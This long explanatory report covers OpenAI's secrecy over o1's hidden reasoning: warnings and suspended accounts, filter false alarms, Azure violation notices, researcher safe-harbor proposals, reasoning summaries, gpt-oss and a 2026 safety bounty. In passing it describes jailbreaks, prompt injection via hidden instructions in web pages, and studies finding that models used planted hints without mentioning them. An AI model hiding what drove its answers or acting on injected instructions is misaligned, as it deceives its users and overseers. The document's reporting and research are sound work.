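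The legal commitment would have changed little for a person warned over o1, since OpenAI had not threatened to sue, though the waiver would at least have weakened the claim that a researcher had violated the terms. The technical commitment would have helped much more, because it dealt with the loss of access that the email threatened. It also barred companies from limiting research merely because it might be against their interests, so OpenAI could not have used competitive advantage to justify penalising a good-faith study of the hidden reasoning. The paper acknowledged that companies would worry about protecting their intellectual property and that the details needed more work.

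The proposal also needed a way to separate researchers from everyone else. In one version, researchers register in advance, giving their affiliation, topic and account identifier. If the company's systems flag an account, its staff check for a registration before deciding what to do, and they may suspend an account that has none. OpenAI sent its first warnings within a day of releasing o1, so only people with a broad registration already in place could have benefited. Figueroa, who worked at Mozilla, might have qualified. Thebes, known only by a screen name, probably would not, and neither would the forum user with the cave puzzle, who was not doing research in any formal sense. Ordinary users needed a more accurate filter, which a safe harbor would not have given them.

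Researchers kept calling for better protection after the warnings. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, summarised by Longpre and Appel (2025) in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, discusses how outsiders should report flaws in AI systems. Its 34 authors come from 24 organisations, including Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI. They warned that companies' bans on "reverse engineering", read broadly, can deter people from looking for flaws. They asked for legal safe harbor, reward schemes that cover safety as well as security, and a way to report anonymously. They also designed a standard flaw report and proposed a coordination centre that would pass reports on to every company affected, since a flaw in one system often exists in others.

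If these arrangements had existed in 2024, a researcher who found that o1 leaked its reasoning would have had a form to fill in, a place to send it and perhaps a reward. (OpenAI opened a separate bounty for safety problems in March 2026.) As Longpre and Appel describe it, the safe harbor in this proposal is again a promise not to take legal action, so OpenAI could still have closed the researcher's account. The standard report might even have increased that risk, because it includes a measure of how often the flaw appears. Measuring this means running the same prompt many times, and OpenAI had threatened to withdraw access after "additional violations". An outsider could hardly have produced a good report on o1 without the account protection the 2024 paper proposed.

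The US government considered the matter at about the same time, under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Researchers had asked for an exemption covering studies of harmful or undesirable output from generative AI, such as biased or sexually explicit content. Opponents replied that the request was too broad and premature.

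The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in a final rule published on 28 October 2024, about six weeks after the first warnings (Federal Register, 2024). The Register of Copyrights had accepted that the research was important but found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not help. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these decisions, disagreed. It thought that section 1201 did not apply to most of the activities but that some prompts might fall under it, and it gave weight to academics' statements that the law had a chilling effect on their work. The Librarian suggested that Congress take up the issue.

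The refusal brought researchers some reassurance. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Register's full recommendation made clear that section 1201 is not violated merely by using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection, opening a new account after a ban, or getting round a limit on how fast a user can send requests. The Center favoured the exemption and so had some reason to look for good news, but its account fits the reasons in the final rule. It also cautioned that other laws might still apply, especially the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

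The decision reduced the risk of one kind of lawsuit for the people OpenAI had warned, but OpenAI had not threatened that kind of lawsuit. An exemption would not have protected them any further, because OpenAI's power to suspend accounts came from its contract with its customers. If OpenAI had banned Figueroa, he could have opened a second account without violating section 1201, as the Copyright Office read it, but OpenAI could have closed that account too.

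## Blocked prompts and suspended accounts among developers, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI could also suspend customers who used o1 through the API, and within months of the release some developers reported that they had been suspended. They said they had only been writing ordinary software. A suspension can harm a developer more than a ChatGPT subscriber, because one API account may run a product that many other people use. In 2025 Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, took similar action against its own customers and gave them a fuller explanation.

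### The invalid_prompt error

When OpenAI refused an API request to o1, the developer's program received an error with the code "invalid_prompt" and the message "your prompt was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy", almost the same words as the notice in ChatGPT. The field that can identify the faulty part of a request was empty. OpenAI asked the developer to try a different prompt and linked to the "advice on prompting" in its guide to reasoning models.

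The linked advice misled at least one developer, who wanted the model to check a long and complex prompt for contradictions. In *O1 (mini & preview) API*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, the developer described finding a tip to include only the most relevant documents, so that the model does not overcomplicate its response, and concluded that the long prompt had broken this rule. But the tip is about getting better answers and does not imply that OpenAI refuses long prompts. The developer could not shorten the prompt, since the point was to check it as it stood, and asked whether there was any solution other than moving to R1, a competing model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

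A blocked prompt is also hard for a program to handle. Someone using ChatGPT can reword a question, but a program sends the prompt its developer wrote, often combined with text from its users. If OpenAI refuses the request, the program fails for a user who may never have seen the prompt.

### Code files, "hello" and a sample prompt

Most forum posts about the error have no visible date, but the forum's sequential thread numbers and the models that posters mention narrow down when the posts were written.

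*O1 (mini & preview) API* is the oldest of the threads. Its title names only the two models released in September 2024, so it probably began before OpenAI offered the full o1 to developers that December. The developer who opened it was sending code files they described as non-sensitive. Requests of about 400 lines or more failed, and the same prompt would then "almost certainly" fail again, even when cut to about two lines. The remaining lines may have contained whatever set off the filter. OpenAI may also have treated the account more strictly after the first refusal, but the developer did not test this with an unrelated prompt.

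The only thread with an exact date is *Flagged for potentially violating our usage policy* (2025), where the blocked request is timestamped 18 January 2025. A developer using Roo Cline, a coding assistant that attaches project details to each request, had asked o1 to let users of a chat program edit and delete their conversations. Roo Cline added a long list of files, most of which had "prompt" in their path because the project was a program for working with prompts. One was called "SAM Marcus New System Prompt". A filter looking for attempts to get at a model's hidden text might well have reacted to a list like that, though nobody in the thread tried the request without it.

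Another poster replied that OpenAI wanted to stop people from obtaining o1's internal reasoning and did "a bad job" of detecting them. The poster also complained that the problem had gone on for a month without acknowledgement, which would mean it began, or at least increased sharply, in mid-December 2024.

The largest group of complaints is in the thread *Your prompt was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy*. The thread appears to predate the one from 18 January, since it has a lower number, and one poster mentions o1-pro, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024. The developer who opened it had a prompt flagged by o1-mini that GPT-4o accepted. The same prompt worked with o1-mini from a friend's account.

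A developer with the screen name momomq201 reported that o1-mini refused every prompt, including "hello" and a sample from OpenAI's own documentation. The sample asked for a small Python program and told the model to "Only supply your reasoning at the beginning and end". Another poster thought it was obvious that OpenAI had set up the error to protect its trade secret, and that "supply your reasoning" was effectively a banned phrase. Momomq201 replied with a link to the sample, which was in the same guide that OpenAI linked in the error message.

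OpenAI's recommended sample prompt failed on momomq201's account, but so did "hello", so the sample would have failed there whatever its wording. The other poster ran it on o1-mini in ChatGPT and it went through. The failure is therefore not strong evidence of a careless filter.

Momomq201 had also tried adding "my request is fine, just keep going" to a prompt, on the advice of an earlier forum post. Another poster suspected that this sentence had caused the refusal. Developers were guessing at the filter's rules and sharing fixes, some of which looked more suspicious than the original prompts.

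In *O1 model error and no support from openai*, a thread with a higher number than the January one, a developer posted a complete request to o1-mini. It contained only the word "hello" and produced the same error.

### Blocked prompts or blocked accounts

Momomq201 registered a new account and reported that o1-mini worked normally from it. Together with the friend's successful test, this suggests that some accounts had been marked in OpenAI's system, deliberately or through a fault, and were refused regardless of the prompt. A filter that judges prompts may sometimes refuse "hello" by mistake, but it is unlikely to refuse everything from one account while accepting the same text from another. One poster described "a class of accounts that seems to be getting nothing but refusals".

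The error message wrongly told those customers that their prompt was the problem and invited them to try again, when no prompt would have worked. Trying again may also have been risky, if OpenAI counted each refusal against the account.

The developer who published the "hello" request wrote that, after several rounds of emails, OpenAI "finally admitted it was their issue" and then stopped replying. This is one user's claim, and the developer attached the admission as an image without quoting it, so it is unclear whether OpenAI admitted to a fault in the filter, a fault affecting this account, or something less specific. An admission of some kind is plausible, since refusing "hello" is hard to defend.

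### Lost accounts

After the first refusals, momomq201 sent several more requests by hand with a command-line tool, and all of them failed. OpenAI then disabled the account's API access, writing that momomq201 or a member of the same organisation was using the API "in ways that violate our policies". In the email that PC Gamer had quoted in September 2024, OpenAI had threatened only the loss of access to o1. momomq201 also reported losing access to the organisation's management page and being unable to reach the money left in the account.

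Another developer in the thread had lost an account the week before. This person had used OpenAI's API since GPT-3 and reported no trouble in three years, until shortly after starting to use the o1 models. Like the Wumpus World user in September, the developer suspected that o1's hidden reasoning had set off the filter. A model asked to summarise a newspaper article might consider whether the summary infringes copyright, and an automated filter could flag that passage as a violation. This could explain scattered refusals of harmless work, but it is a much weaker explanation for the refusal of "hello".

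These two are the only developers in the thread who clearly state that OpenAI closed their accounts. Others feared it would. One of them had spent more than $1,000 on the API, and a poster who called the situation "heartbreaking" had spent over $10,000. Neither of the two who lost accounts published a full history of their requests, so something else may have contributed. But both linked the loss to o1, and momomq201's account was closed directly after a series of these errors.

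One developer with a product on the market also asked in the same thread whether any malicious user of an application could get the whole developer account suspended, since the user's text becomes part of the prompt. Another poster said OpenAI was "treating organizations like they are the end user". Unlike a ChatGPT subscriber, an API customer may have to answer for what thousands of strangers type.

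One developer ran recent prompts through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a service that checks text for harmful content. It flagged none of them, including the first that o1-preview had refused. This is unsurprising, since asking a model how it reasoned is not harmful content in the ordinary sense, but it meant that developers had no official way to check for this violation before sending a request.

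Other posters advised developers to stop using o1 as soon as the errors became regular. One developer agreed, then asked how anyone who had stopped would find out that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

### Why most flags fall on innocent people

Even a good filter would probably raise some false alarms, because very few people try to extract hidden reasoning. Suppose, for example, that 1 request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt, and that the filter catches 95% of those attempts and wrongly flags 1% of all other requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 95 of the 100 attempts and 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. About 9% of its 1,094 flags would be correct.

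The next table changes one invented number at a time.

| Extraction attempts | Attempts caught | Harmless requests flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 9 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 9 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 49 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 1 in 100 |

Catching every attempt makes almost no difference to the share of flags that are wrong. Reducing false alarms to a tenth lowers that share sharply, to about half. None of these figures comes from OpenAI, and its real filter may have been much better or worse than the one assumed here.

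Even when only 9 flags in 100 are correct, blocking a prompt can be reasonable if the person can send a different one, but suspending an account on the same evidence is much harder to defend. Under the first set of numbers, a program that sends 1,000 harmless requests a day would get about ten flags daily, so any rule that suspends accounts after a fixed number of flags would soon suspend the busiest honest customers.

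OpenAI could look instead at the share of an account's requests that are flagged. In the example, this would be about 1% for an honest customer and 95% for someone who only attempted extraction. But this works only if false alarms occur at random. Roo Cline attaches similar project details to each request, so if those details cause a false alarm once, they will probably cause it again, and an honest customer's record could look like an attacker's.

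Another problem, raised by a poster in *O1 (mini & preview) API*, is that people report harmless prompts that the filter blocked, but nobody reports prompts that it should have stopped. The poster guessed that 99% of complaints to OpenAI would be about wrongly blocked prompts, so the company would always appear to be too strict. The forum threads have a similar bias. They show that false alarms happened and that some were absurd, but not how often, since developers whose requests went through had no reason to post, and people whom the filter had rightly caught had good reason not to.

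### Azure's notices in 2025

Azure customers use OpenAI's models under Microsoft's rules, chiefly its Acceptable Use Policy, and Microsoft decides what happens to their accounts. In *Tracking ID Q_3X-BQ0 and Incident ID 690203503*, Powell (2025) asked for help on Microsoft's question-and-answer site on 26 September 2025, after the company had received a violation notice. A mirrored copy of the thread reproduces the notice.

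Microsoft said it could slow down a customer's requests and allow 24 hours to fix the problem, suspend the affected resource (the customer's own installation of the service), or suspend the whole subscription. Powell's company was at the first stage. Powell wanted to know which prompt had caused the violation, because the company had not changed its prompts recently. If that is right, either the filter had changed or Microsoft had started to act on flags it had previously ignored.

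The notice included two error messages, one for a "chain-of-thought distillation violation" and one for requests about dangerous biology. Microsoft gave the biology message its own wording, about limiting access to content for safety reasons. The distillation message was the same "potentially violating our usage policy" message that developers had been posting on OpenAI's forum. So by September 2025, at least on Azure, this vague message referred specifically to attempts to get at the model's reasoning. That supports the posters who had guessed as much, though OpenAI may also have used the message for other violations in 2024. The word "distillation" suggests a commercial motive.

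On 8 October, 12 days after the question, a Microsoft moderator passed on an answer from the product team, which restored the affected resource the next day. Powell had been given 24 hours to solve the problem. The team advised removing phrases such as "think step by step", "explain your reasoning" and "show me your thought process" from prompts, along with instructions to write out the thinking steps between special tags. It also recommended blocking such requests before they reached the model. The moderator suggested recording each refused request with its prompt, which would have let Powell identify the prompts at fault.

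Many companies had presumably written "think step by step" into prompts for older models, and could commit a violation by using one of those prompts unchanged with a reasoning model.

Microsoft contacted a second Azure customer about chain-of-thought distillation violations, according to *Enabling Reasoning Steps Feature in Compliance with AUP*, a GitHub discussion by Messatsu92 that was online in a mirrored copy by November 2025. The company's internal assistant showed users the steps behind each answer, which the company considered essential in regulated work, where people need to know why the model reached a conclusion. It did not want the raw chain of thought and asked for a cleaned-up version that complied with the rules. In the meantime, it had switched off the display of the steps.

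The person who replied, apparently from Microsoft, said in "a non-legal explanation" that customers may show the reasoning summaries the service provides but should not ask a reasoning model to "think step by step" or explain its reasoning. The person said that Microsoft sees such prompts as a way to reach the hidden text, and that the summaries make them unnecessary. This was a clearer answer than OpenAI's forum users had received, but it treats asking for an explanation as trying to extract the hidden text. A model can explain its answer without copying out its chain of thought, and a regulated business may need an explanation written for the person affected by a decision.

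Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI reasoning models*, in a copy from April 2026, warns that extracting raw reasoning by any method other than the summary setting may violate the Acceptable Use Policy and may lead to "throttling or suspension when detected". The Chinese version on Microsoft's site had the same warning in May 2026. The warning is missing from Microsoft's page of 14 July 2025 and from a copy of 12 August, so Microsoft added it later and may have sent Powell's notice before the guide mentioned the offence.

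The August copy also told customers to apply for access to the summaries, so a company without approval could not ask for the reasoning or show the summaries in its place.

The same Microsoft guide describes a GPT-5 feature that lets the model explain its plan before it calls a function, which means asking the customer's program to do something. Microsoft suggests encouraging this by telling the model to "ALWAYS output your plan to the user before calling any function". This instruction presumably complies with the rules, because a plan written for the user is part of the visible answer. But it is close in meaning to "output thinking steps", which Powell's company had to remove, so customers and filters could easily fail to distinguish the two.

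### Support, warnings and appeals

OpenAI's help pages describe its procedure for warnings and appeals. The versions quoted below are from 2026, so they do not show what OpenAI told the developers who lost access in 2024 and 2025.

In the June version, OpenAI listed circumventing "security or access restrictions" among the reasons for deactivating an account. It said that it first sends a warning for some violations, and that a customer who does not deal with the problem within the stated time may lose the account. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, from July, called a warning "a notice, not an immediate suspension" and gave attempts to get around safety filters as one reason for receiving one.

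By November, OpenAI had put the appeal procedure on one page. It asks customers who think a warning, suspension or closure was a mistake to use the appeal link in its email. People who cannot find the email about a warning or closure can use a form, and OpenAI asks anyone who has lost access without receiving an email to contact support. An appeal against a warning or closure should include the user and organisation IDs and explain why the decision was wrong. In the July version, OpenAI had promised to respond "as promptly as possible". It left that promise out of the November page and warned that a review does not guarantee the return of the account.

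OpenAI tells customers to look for the reason in its notification, but the part of the email that momomq201 quoted mentioned only a policy violation. A customer contesting the decision without knowing the reason would have to defend months of requests, possibly including text typed by other people. OpenAI also recommends the moderation endpoint to developers who have received a warning, but in the earlier test the endpoint did not flag the kind of prompt o1 refused.

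The developers who contacted OpenAI in the winter of 2024 to 2025 reported little success. Momomq201 had no reply after nearly four days, then received standard answers from two support staff members and turned to a third. Another customer got an email saying OpenAI had solved the problem, found it had not, and switched accounts. Only the developer who had used the API since GPT-3 reported getting an account back, and that took weeks.

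OpenAI's forum support had become more specific by the time GPT-5 came out in August 2025. In *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, someone who was apparently on OpenAI's staff recommended sending GPT-5 a bare "Hello". If that worked, the cause was probably an instruction stored in the developer's template, and the developer should put the instructions back gradually and "avoid chain-of-thought requests". If it failed, OpenAI wanted the request's time and identifier so that it could investigate. This was a sensible way to tell a blocked prompt from a blocked account. One user in the thread reported the same error after supplying the information, and staff then asked for the organisation's ID.

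*Account Deactivated*, a later forum thread that was online by August 2026, complains that OpenAI rejected an appeal without explanation and that support gave conflicting answers. The post does not connect the case with prompts about reasoning. The reply said that OpenAI could not safely review individual accounts on a public forum and directed the user back to the appeal link and form.

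## What OpenAI began to show in 2025, and on what conditions

In January 2025, while developers were still complaining about blocked o1 prompts, OpenAI's Chinese competitor DeepSeek released R1, which let users read its raw chain of thought before each answer. Over the next seven months OpenAI began to show more of its models' reasoning, but it did not give customers the raw chain of thought of any model it ran on its own servers.

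| Date in 2025 | What became visible | To whom | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Fuller reasoning summaries for o3-mini | ChatGPT users, including free ones | The raw chain of thought, and all reasoning in the API |
| 16 April | Reasoning summaries for o3 and o4-mini in the API | Organisations that had passed OpenAI's verification | The raw chain of thought |
| April | The same summaries on Azure | Customers whom Microsoft had approved | The raw chain of thought |
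| 5 August | The raw chain of thought of two open-weight models | Anyone who ran them | The raw chain of thought of OpenAI's hosted models |

### R1 and OpenAI's reasons for secrecy

R1's visible reasoning was hugely popular and put pressure on Western developers to show theirs, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum. Some users read it to check how the model reached its answer. This counts against one of OpenAI's reasons for hiding o1's reasoning, user experience, since many people evidently wanted to read long, unpolished reasoning.

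R1's effect on the argument from competitive advantage was less clear. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models to create R1. If that is true, hiding the raw text did not prevent it. If it is false, a competitor built a strong reasoning model without OpenAI's help, and the hidden text was less valuable than OpenAI had thought. OpenAI could still reply that publishing the raw text would have made copying easier.

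OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users he believed the company had been on the wrong side of history about open-sourcing its research. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported the remark and described the change to o3-mini as a possible first step towards more transparency. But Altman was talking about open-sourcing, which is different from showing customers a closed model's reasoning.

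### Fuller summaries for o3-mini

o3-mini was a cheaper reasoning model that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025. Free users of ChatGPT got access to it, whereas OpenAI had offered o1-preview only to paying subscribers at first. On 6 February the company announced on X an "updated chain of thought" for o3-mini. JikGuard's *OpenAI's o3-mini now lets you see the AI's thought process* reproduces the post, which covers free and paid users, with o3-mini-high for paid users only. In OpenAI's demonstration, somebody asked "How is today not a Friday?" and could open a menu that laid out the steps behind the answer.

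Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, reported the change the next day and linked it to R1. OpenAI left it out of its release notes for ChatGPT's models, which have no entry between o3-mini's release and GPT-4.5 on 27 February, so the date comes from the post on X.

OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that day, "These aren't the raw CoTs but it's a big step closer", in a post that Mezha's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) reproduces. He added that when OpenAI had briefed people about o1-preview before its release, seeing the chain of thought live was usually what convinced them that the model was important. So OpenAI knew from the start that the text impressed the people who saw it, but did not show it to customers for five months.

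OpenAI's own label was less clear than Brown's post. A user who opened a menu called "chain of thought" could easily think they were reading what the model had written. TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* reported a user backlash to the change.

The earlier summaries had been only high-level overviews, according to TechTalks. With the fuller ones, a developer could try a failing prompt in ChatGPT and get a better idea of which step o3-mini had got wrong. The fuller summaries helped much less with research on whether a model's account of its reasoning is honest, because readers still could not tell what the summarizer had left out.

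The change also had no visible effect on enforcement, which continued on OpenAI's API and on Azure.

### Summaries in the API

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. In *This week's launches*, a post for developers, the company recommended its newer interface, the Responses API, partly because it could send reasoning summaries while the customer waited for the answer. Organisations had to pass verification to get these summaries.

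OpenAI sorts API customers into five tiers. Customers on tiers 4 and 5 could use o3 straight away, and those on lower tiers could get access by verifying their organisations. Customers on every tier, including 4 and 5, had to verify to read summaries of o3's reasoning.

In May, OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* presented summaries as new, and OpenAI's *Dev Digest* listed them among that month's releases. The April post had already described them, so the May announcement probably just publicised or extended an existing feature.

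The API leaves out the summary unless a developer asks for it in each request. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, includes a sample request for the capital of France. In the summary, the model is "looking at a straightforward question" and considers adding a hint of the city's charm. The answer is a single sentence that leaves this out. The summary therefore shows a little of what the model considered and rejected, which people like Willison had been asking for. It reads like the model's own notes because it is in the first person, but it is a summarizer's account of them.

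Developers complained on OpenAI's forum that o3 often returned no reasoning summary, even when they asked for a detailed one. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone who was apparently on OpenAI's staff replied that this was known and expected under certain conditions, particularly when the request gave the model tools to use, and promised to bring improvements already made for GPT-5 to o3. Microsoft likewise told Azure customers that the service does not produce a summary for every step. A missing summary is therefore not evidence that the model did little reasoning. The gaps also matter for safety research, because a model with tools can take actions, and those are the cases in which outsiders would most like to know what it was planning.

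OpenAI also began to send some customers the hidden reasoning itself, which they had paid for, in an encrypted form they could not read. A reasoning model works better over several requests if it can use its earlier reasoning, but some customers do not let OpenAI store their data. The API can give these customers an encrypted copy to send back with their next request.

In *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, OpenAI says it shows reasoning tokens only in summarized form "for safety". It does not mention competitive advantage there, though that was one of the reasons it gave in September 2024 for hiding o1's reasoning.

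### The identity check

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes the check as of November 2026. OpenAI may ask for proof of the organisation's legal status, proof of a person's identity, or both. For the identity check, the person needs an original government-issued document from a supported country and may have to take a selfie. Student cards and company badges do not count. One person can verify only one account or organisation.

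OpenAI no longer mentions reasoning summaries on that page. In its developer guide, however, OpenAI still told developers in June 2026 that they might need to verify their organisation before using summaries with the latest models, "to ensure safe deployment".

The check is a reasonable safeguard against some dangers, since a company that knows its customers can more easily trace someone who misuses a model. However, it does not fit OpenAI's reluctance to show people unaligned text. Free ChatGPT users could read o3-mini's summaries without a check, and the public is presumably more likely than professional developers to be upset by a strange passage. The difference makes more sense as protection against copying, because a program can collect summaries in bulk through the API, and allowing only one verification per person makes it harder to spread that work over many accounts.

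For outside researchers, the main drawback was losing anonymity. Thebes, who had reported the "scary letter" under a screen name, would have had to give OpenAI a real name to read a summary through the API. In *Reasoning no longer available in API responses?*, one forum user called the check an intrusion and the data it collects "personal information waiting for security breach".

OpenAI could also refuse to verify an organisation. In *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible*, a user who could not complete verification received a reply, apparently from staff, saying that OpenAI had probably already evaluated the organisation and rejected it on "internal trust criteria". The reply did not explain the criteria, so researchers with a policy warning on their record could reasonably wonder whether it would count against them. The reply offered a manual review through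 support, but by November 2026 OpenAI was telling customers that nobody could manually override a result and that it would not give further details of a decision. Rejected customers kept their existing access.

### The same summaries on Azure

Microsoft began by limiting access to the models more tightly. In March 2025 it required Azure customers to register even for o1 and o3-mini, and chose among them by its own eligibility criteria. It added instructions for reasoning summaries to its documentation soon after OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. *Diff Insight Report* (2025), a third-party log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, recorded the new section by 19 April, and a sample response in Microsoft's guide is timestamped 17 April.

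By July Microsoft had opened o1 and o3-mini to everyone but still restricted o3. Any customer could use o4-mini, but had to apply to see its reasoning summaries. In the sample response, o4-mini used 384 reasoning tokens on a question about a well-known research paper, and the summary describes the paper's contents in about 180 words. Nothing in it looks sensitive. A rival might want thousands of such summaries, but a single one could hardly hurt a reader.

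In May 2026, the section on summaries in Microsoft's guide no longer mentioned an application, but it still ruled out any other way of accessing the reasoning.

### Anthropic and Google

While OpenAI began to show more of its models' reasoning in 2025, two of its main competitors began to show less. Anthropic had displayed the full thinking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February. With its Claude 4 models in May, it had a smaller model condense the longer chains of thought, although it said that most were short enough to show whole. It invited developers who needed the raw text to contact its sales team. The same month, Google replaced the raw thoughts that developers could read in AI Studio, its site for trying out Gemini models, with summaries. Developers complained that they had lost a way of finding mistakes in their prompts. By the summer all three companies were offering mainly summaries,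 so OpenAI's secrecy looked less unusual than it had in 2024.

### gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists their licence as the permissive Apache 2.0, with a separate usage policy, and includes a full chain of thought among their features. Anyone who ran one of the models could read all of its output, including its reasoning.

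Once OpenAI decided to publish the weights, it could hardly have kept the reasoning secret. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer has all of its output, including the part that a hosted service would hold back. The software that runs the models also needs access to the reasoning to work properly, since the models can call tools in the middle of a chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the models write their reasoning and their answers to separate channels, so that a program can tell them apart.

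OpenAI said in the same guide that the raw text was "meant for analysis and safety research" by the people running the models. It told them not to show the text to their own users, because it might contain harmful material or reveal the developer's confidential instructions to the model. It recommended showing a summary instead, as OpenAI does in its own products, where a summarizer checks the reasoning and blocks harmful content.

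This is close to what the Center for AI Policy proposed in September 2024, that people who ask for the raw text should take responsibility for reading it. OpenAI now let every developer read unaligned text from two of its models, with some written advice and no waiver. That makes it harder to explain the secrecy around o3's reasoning purely by what the text might contain. OpenAI could answer that a stronger model's reasoning is more dangerous, because a fragment of it could contain better instructions for doing harm. That is a fair point about reasoning on weapons or hacking, but it doesn't explain hiding the reasoning on puzzles.

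The two cases differ more clearly in competitive advantage. Rivals could download the whole gpt-oss model, so they had no need to extract its reasoning, whereas o3's reasoning was still worth protecting. In the gpt-oss guide, OpenAI added a field for raw reasoning to the Responses API format, for other companies that host the models. It said its own hosted models would not offer raw reasoning "for the time being".

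### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers could run experiments with R1 or gpt-oss that had been risky with o1. In the experiment with a planted hint, the researcher can look for the hint in the raw chain of thought. If the model followed the hint without mentioning it there, the omission comes from the model, because no summarizer has edited the text. The researcher can repeat the test thousands of times without asking the model to explain its reasoning or risking the loss of an account.

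Researchers at Anthropic ran this kind of experiment on R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in spring 2025 and found that both models usually failed to mention hints they had used. They chose models whose reasoning they could read. Outsiders could not have run the experiment on o1 because OpenAI hid its reasoning.

Open weights also allow experiments that summaries do not. A researcher can cut a chain of thought off halfway or insert a false step, then let the model continue. If the answer stays the same whatever the changes, the model probably was not relying on the written reasoning. OpenAI's API customers cannot do this because the only copy of the reasoning they receive is encrypted.

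gpt-oss is the closest available stand-in for OpenAI's closed models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, the company trained it with a process similar to the one it used for o4-mini, including a large amount of reinforcement learning, and aimed to make it follow the same published rules of behaviour. If gpt-oss hides a hint or plans to make up a link, it is reasonable to suspect o4-mini of doing so too.

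But outsiders cannot check how similar the training is, because OpenAI has not released o4-mini's training data or reward signals, and small differences in what a company rewards can change what a model writes down. If several open-weight models share a fault, a closed model is more likely to have it too, but this gives no estimate of how often the fault occurs there.

Some questions about OpenAI's closed products can't be answered by studying another model. A researcher who wants to know whether OpenAI's summaries leave out signs of deception needs the summary and the raw text of the same response. The researcher could run their own summarizer on gpt-oss's reasoning and measure what it dropped, but that would test their summarizer, not OpenAI's. Studying gpt-oss also couldn't show whether o1-preview's reasoning had identified a particular answer as false. Only OpenAI and anyone it gave access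 could check that.

### The rules before and after

OpenAI changed its products more than it changed its rules about prompts. When it rewrote its usage policies in October 2025, the much shorter list of prohibited uses still included circumventing safeguards and now also included unsolicited safety testing. Neither item carried the January 2024 exceptions for supported testing and for research. The written rules were therefore stricter for outside researchers than when the first warnings went out. However, OpenAI kept its more welcoming sharing policy online into 2026, and a researcher who read both would have had trouble telling whether an unsolicited study was welcome or banned.

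The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, is addressed to the model, so it does not settle the matter. Under the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), the model should follow instructions from users and developers unless they fall into specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. An example about shoplifting separates the model's conduct from the user's. If a shopkeeper asks about common methods, the model should help. If somebody then misuses the answer, that is "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior", which OpenAI handles under its usage policies and may answer with action against the account. By the same logic, an instruction to keep its reasoning private would give the model a reason to decline a question about it, but would not make asking the question an offence.

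OpenAI's usage policies of January 2024 and October 2025 neither explicitly forbid nor explicitly permit asking a model about its reasoning. The most explicit statements came from outside the policies, in the forum advice to avoid chain-of-thought requests and in Microsoft's list of phrases for an Azure customer to remove, which included "explain your reasoning". OpenAI gave permission just as indirectly, by telling people they could study the raw reasoning of gpt-oss and by giving verified API customers a setting for reasoning summaries.

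The setting gave developers a safer, official way to find out how o3 had reached an answer. They could use it to request a summary under the same terms as any other output, but the same request typed into the prompt could still be blocked.

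## Rewards for reports, distillation and continued blocking in 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI offered to pay outsiders who reported that a model had leaked its hidden reasoning. In November, more than two years after its first warning emails, it added a ban on extracting that reasoning to its usage policies. In between, OpenAI and Anthropic published evidence that people connected with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had tried to collect their models' reasoning on a large scale. The accusations gave OpenAI a stronger case for secrecy than it had made in 2024, but its filters kept catching people who were not copying anything.

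### A reward for leaked reasoning

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March, alongside its older bounty for security flaws. In the older bounty's 2024 rules, OpenAI promised a safe harbor for research on model behaviour but almost never any money. The new programme pays for some faults that are not security flaws in the usual sense. Most involve agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page so that somebody else's agent leaks private data.

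Under a separate heading, "OpenAI Proprietary Information", the company accepts reports of "model generations that return proprietary information related to reasoning". ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* lists several conditions for a report. The fault must lie in the design or implementation of a current product, an attacker must be able to cause material harm with it, and there must be clear steps for fixing it. The researcher must be able to reproduce it consistently, and any victim account must be the researcher's own test account.

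The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and OpenAI decides whether to pay and how much. In 2023, it offered $20,000 for the best security reports.

OpenAI still pays nothing for general jailbreaks, such as prompts that make the model swear or give information anyone could find with a search engine. It runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological threats, and researchers can apply when one opens. It may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and it can fix them. Marco Figueroa, whom OpenAI warned in 2024 over his jailbreaks, could therefore have earned money in 2026 for one that made a model print its hidden reasoning, but probably not for one that only made it break a content rule.

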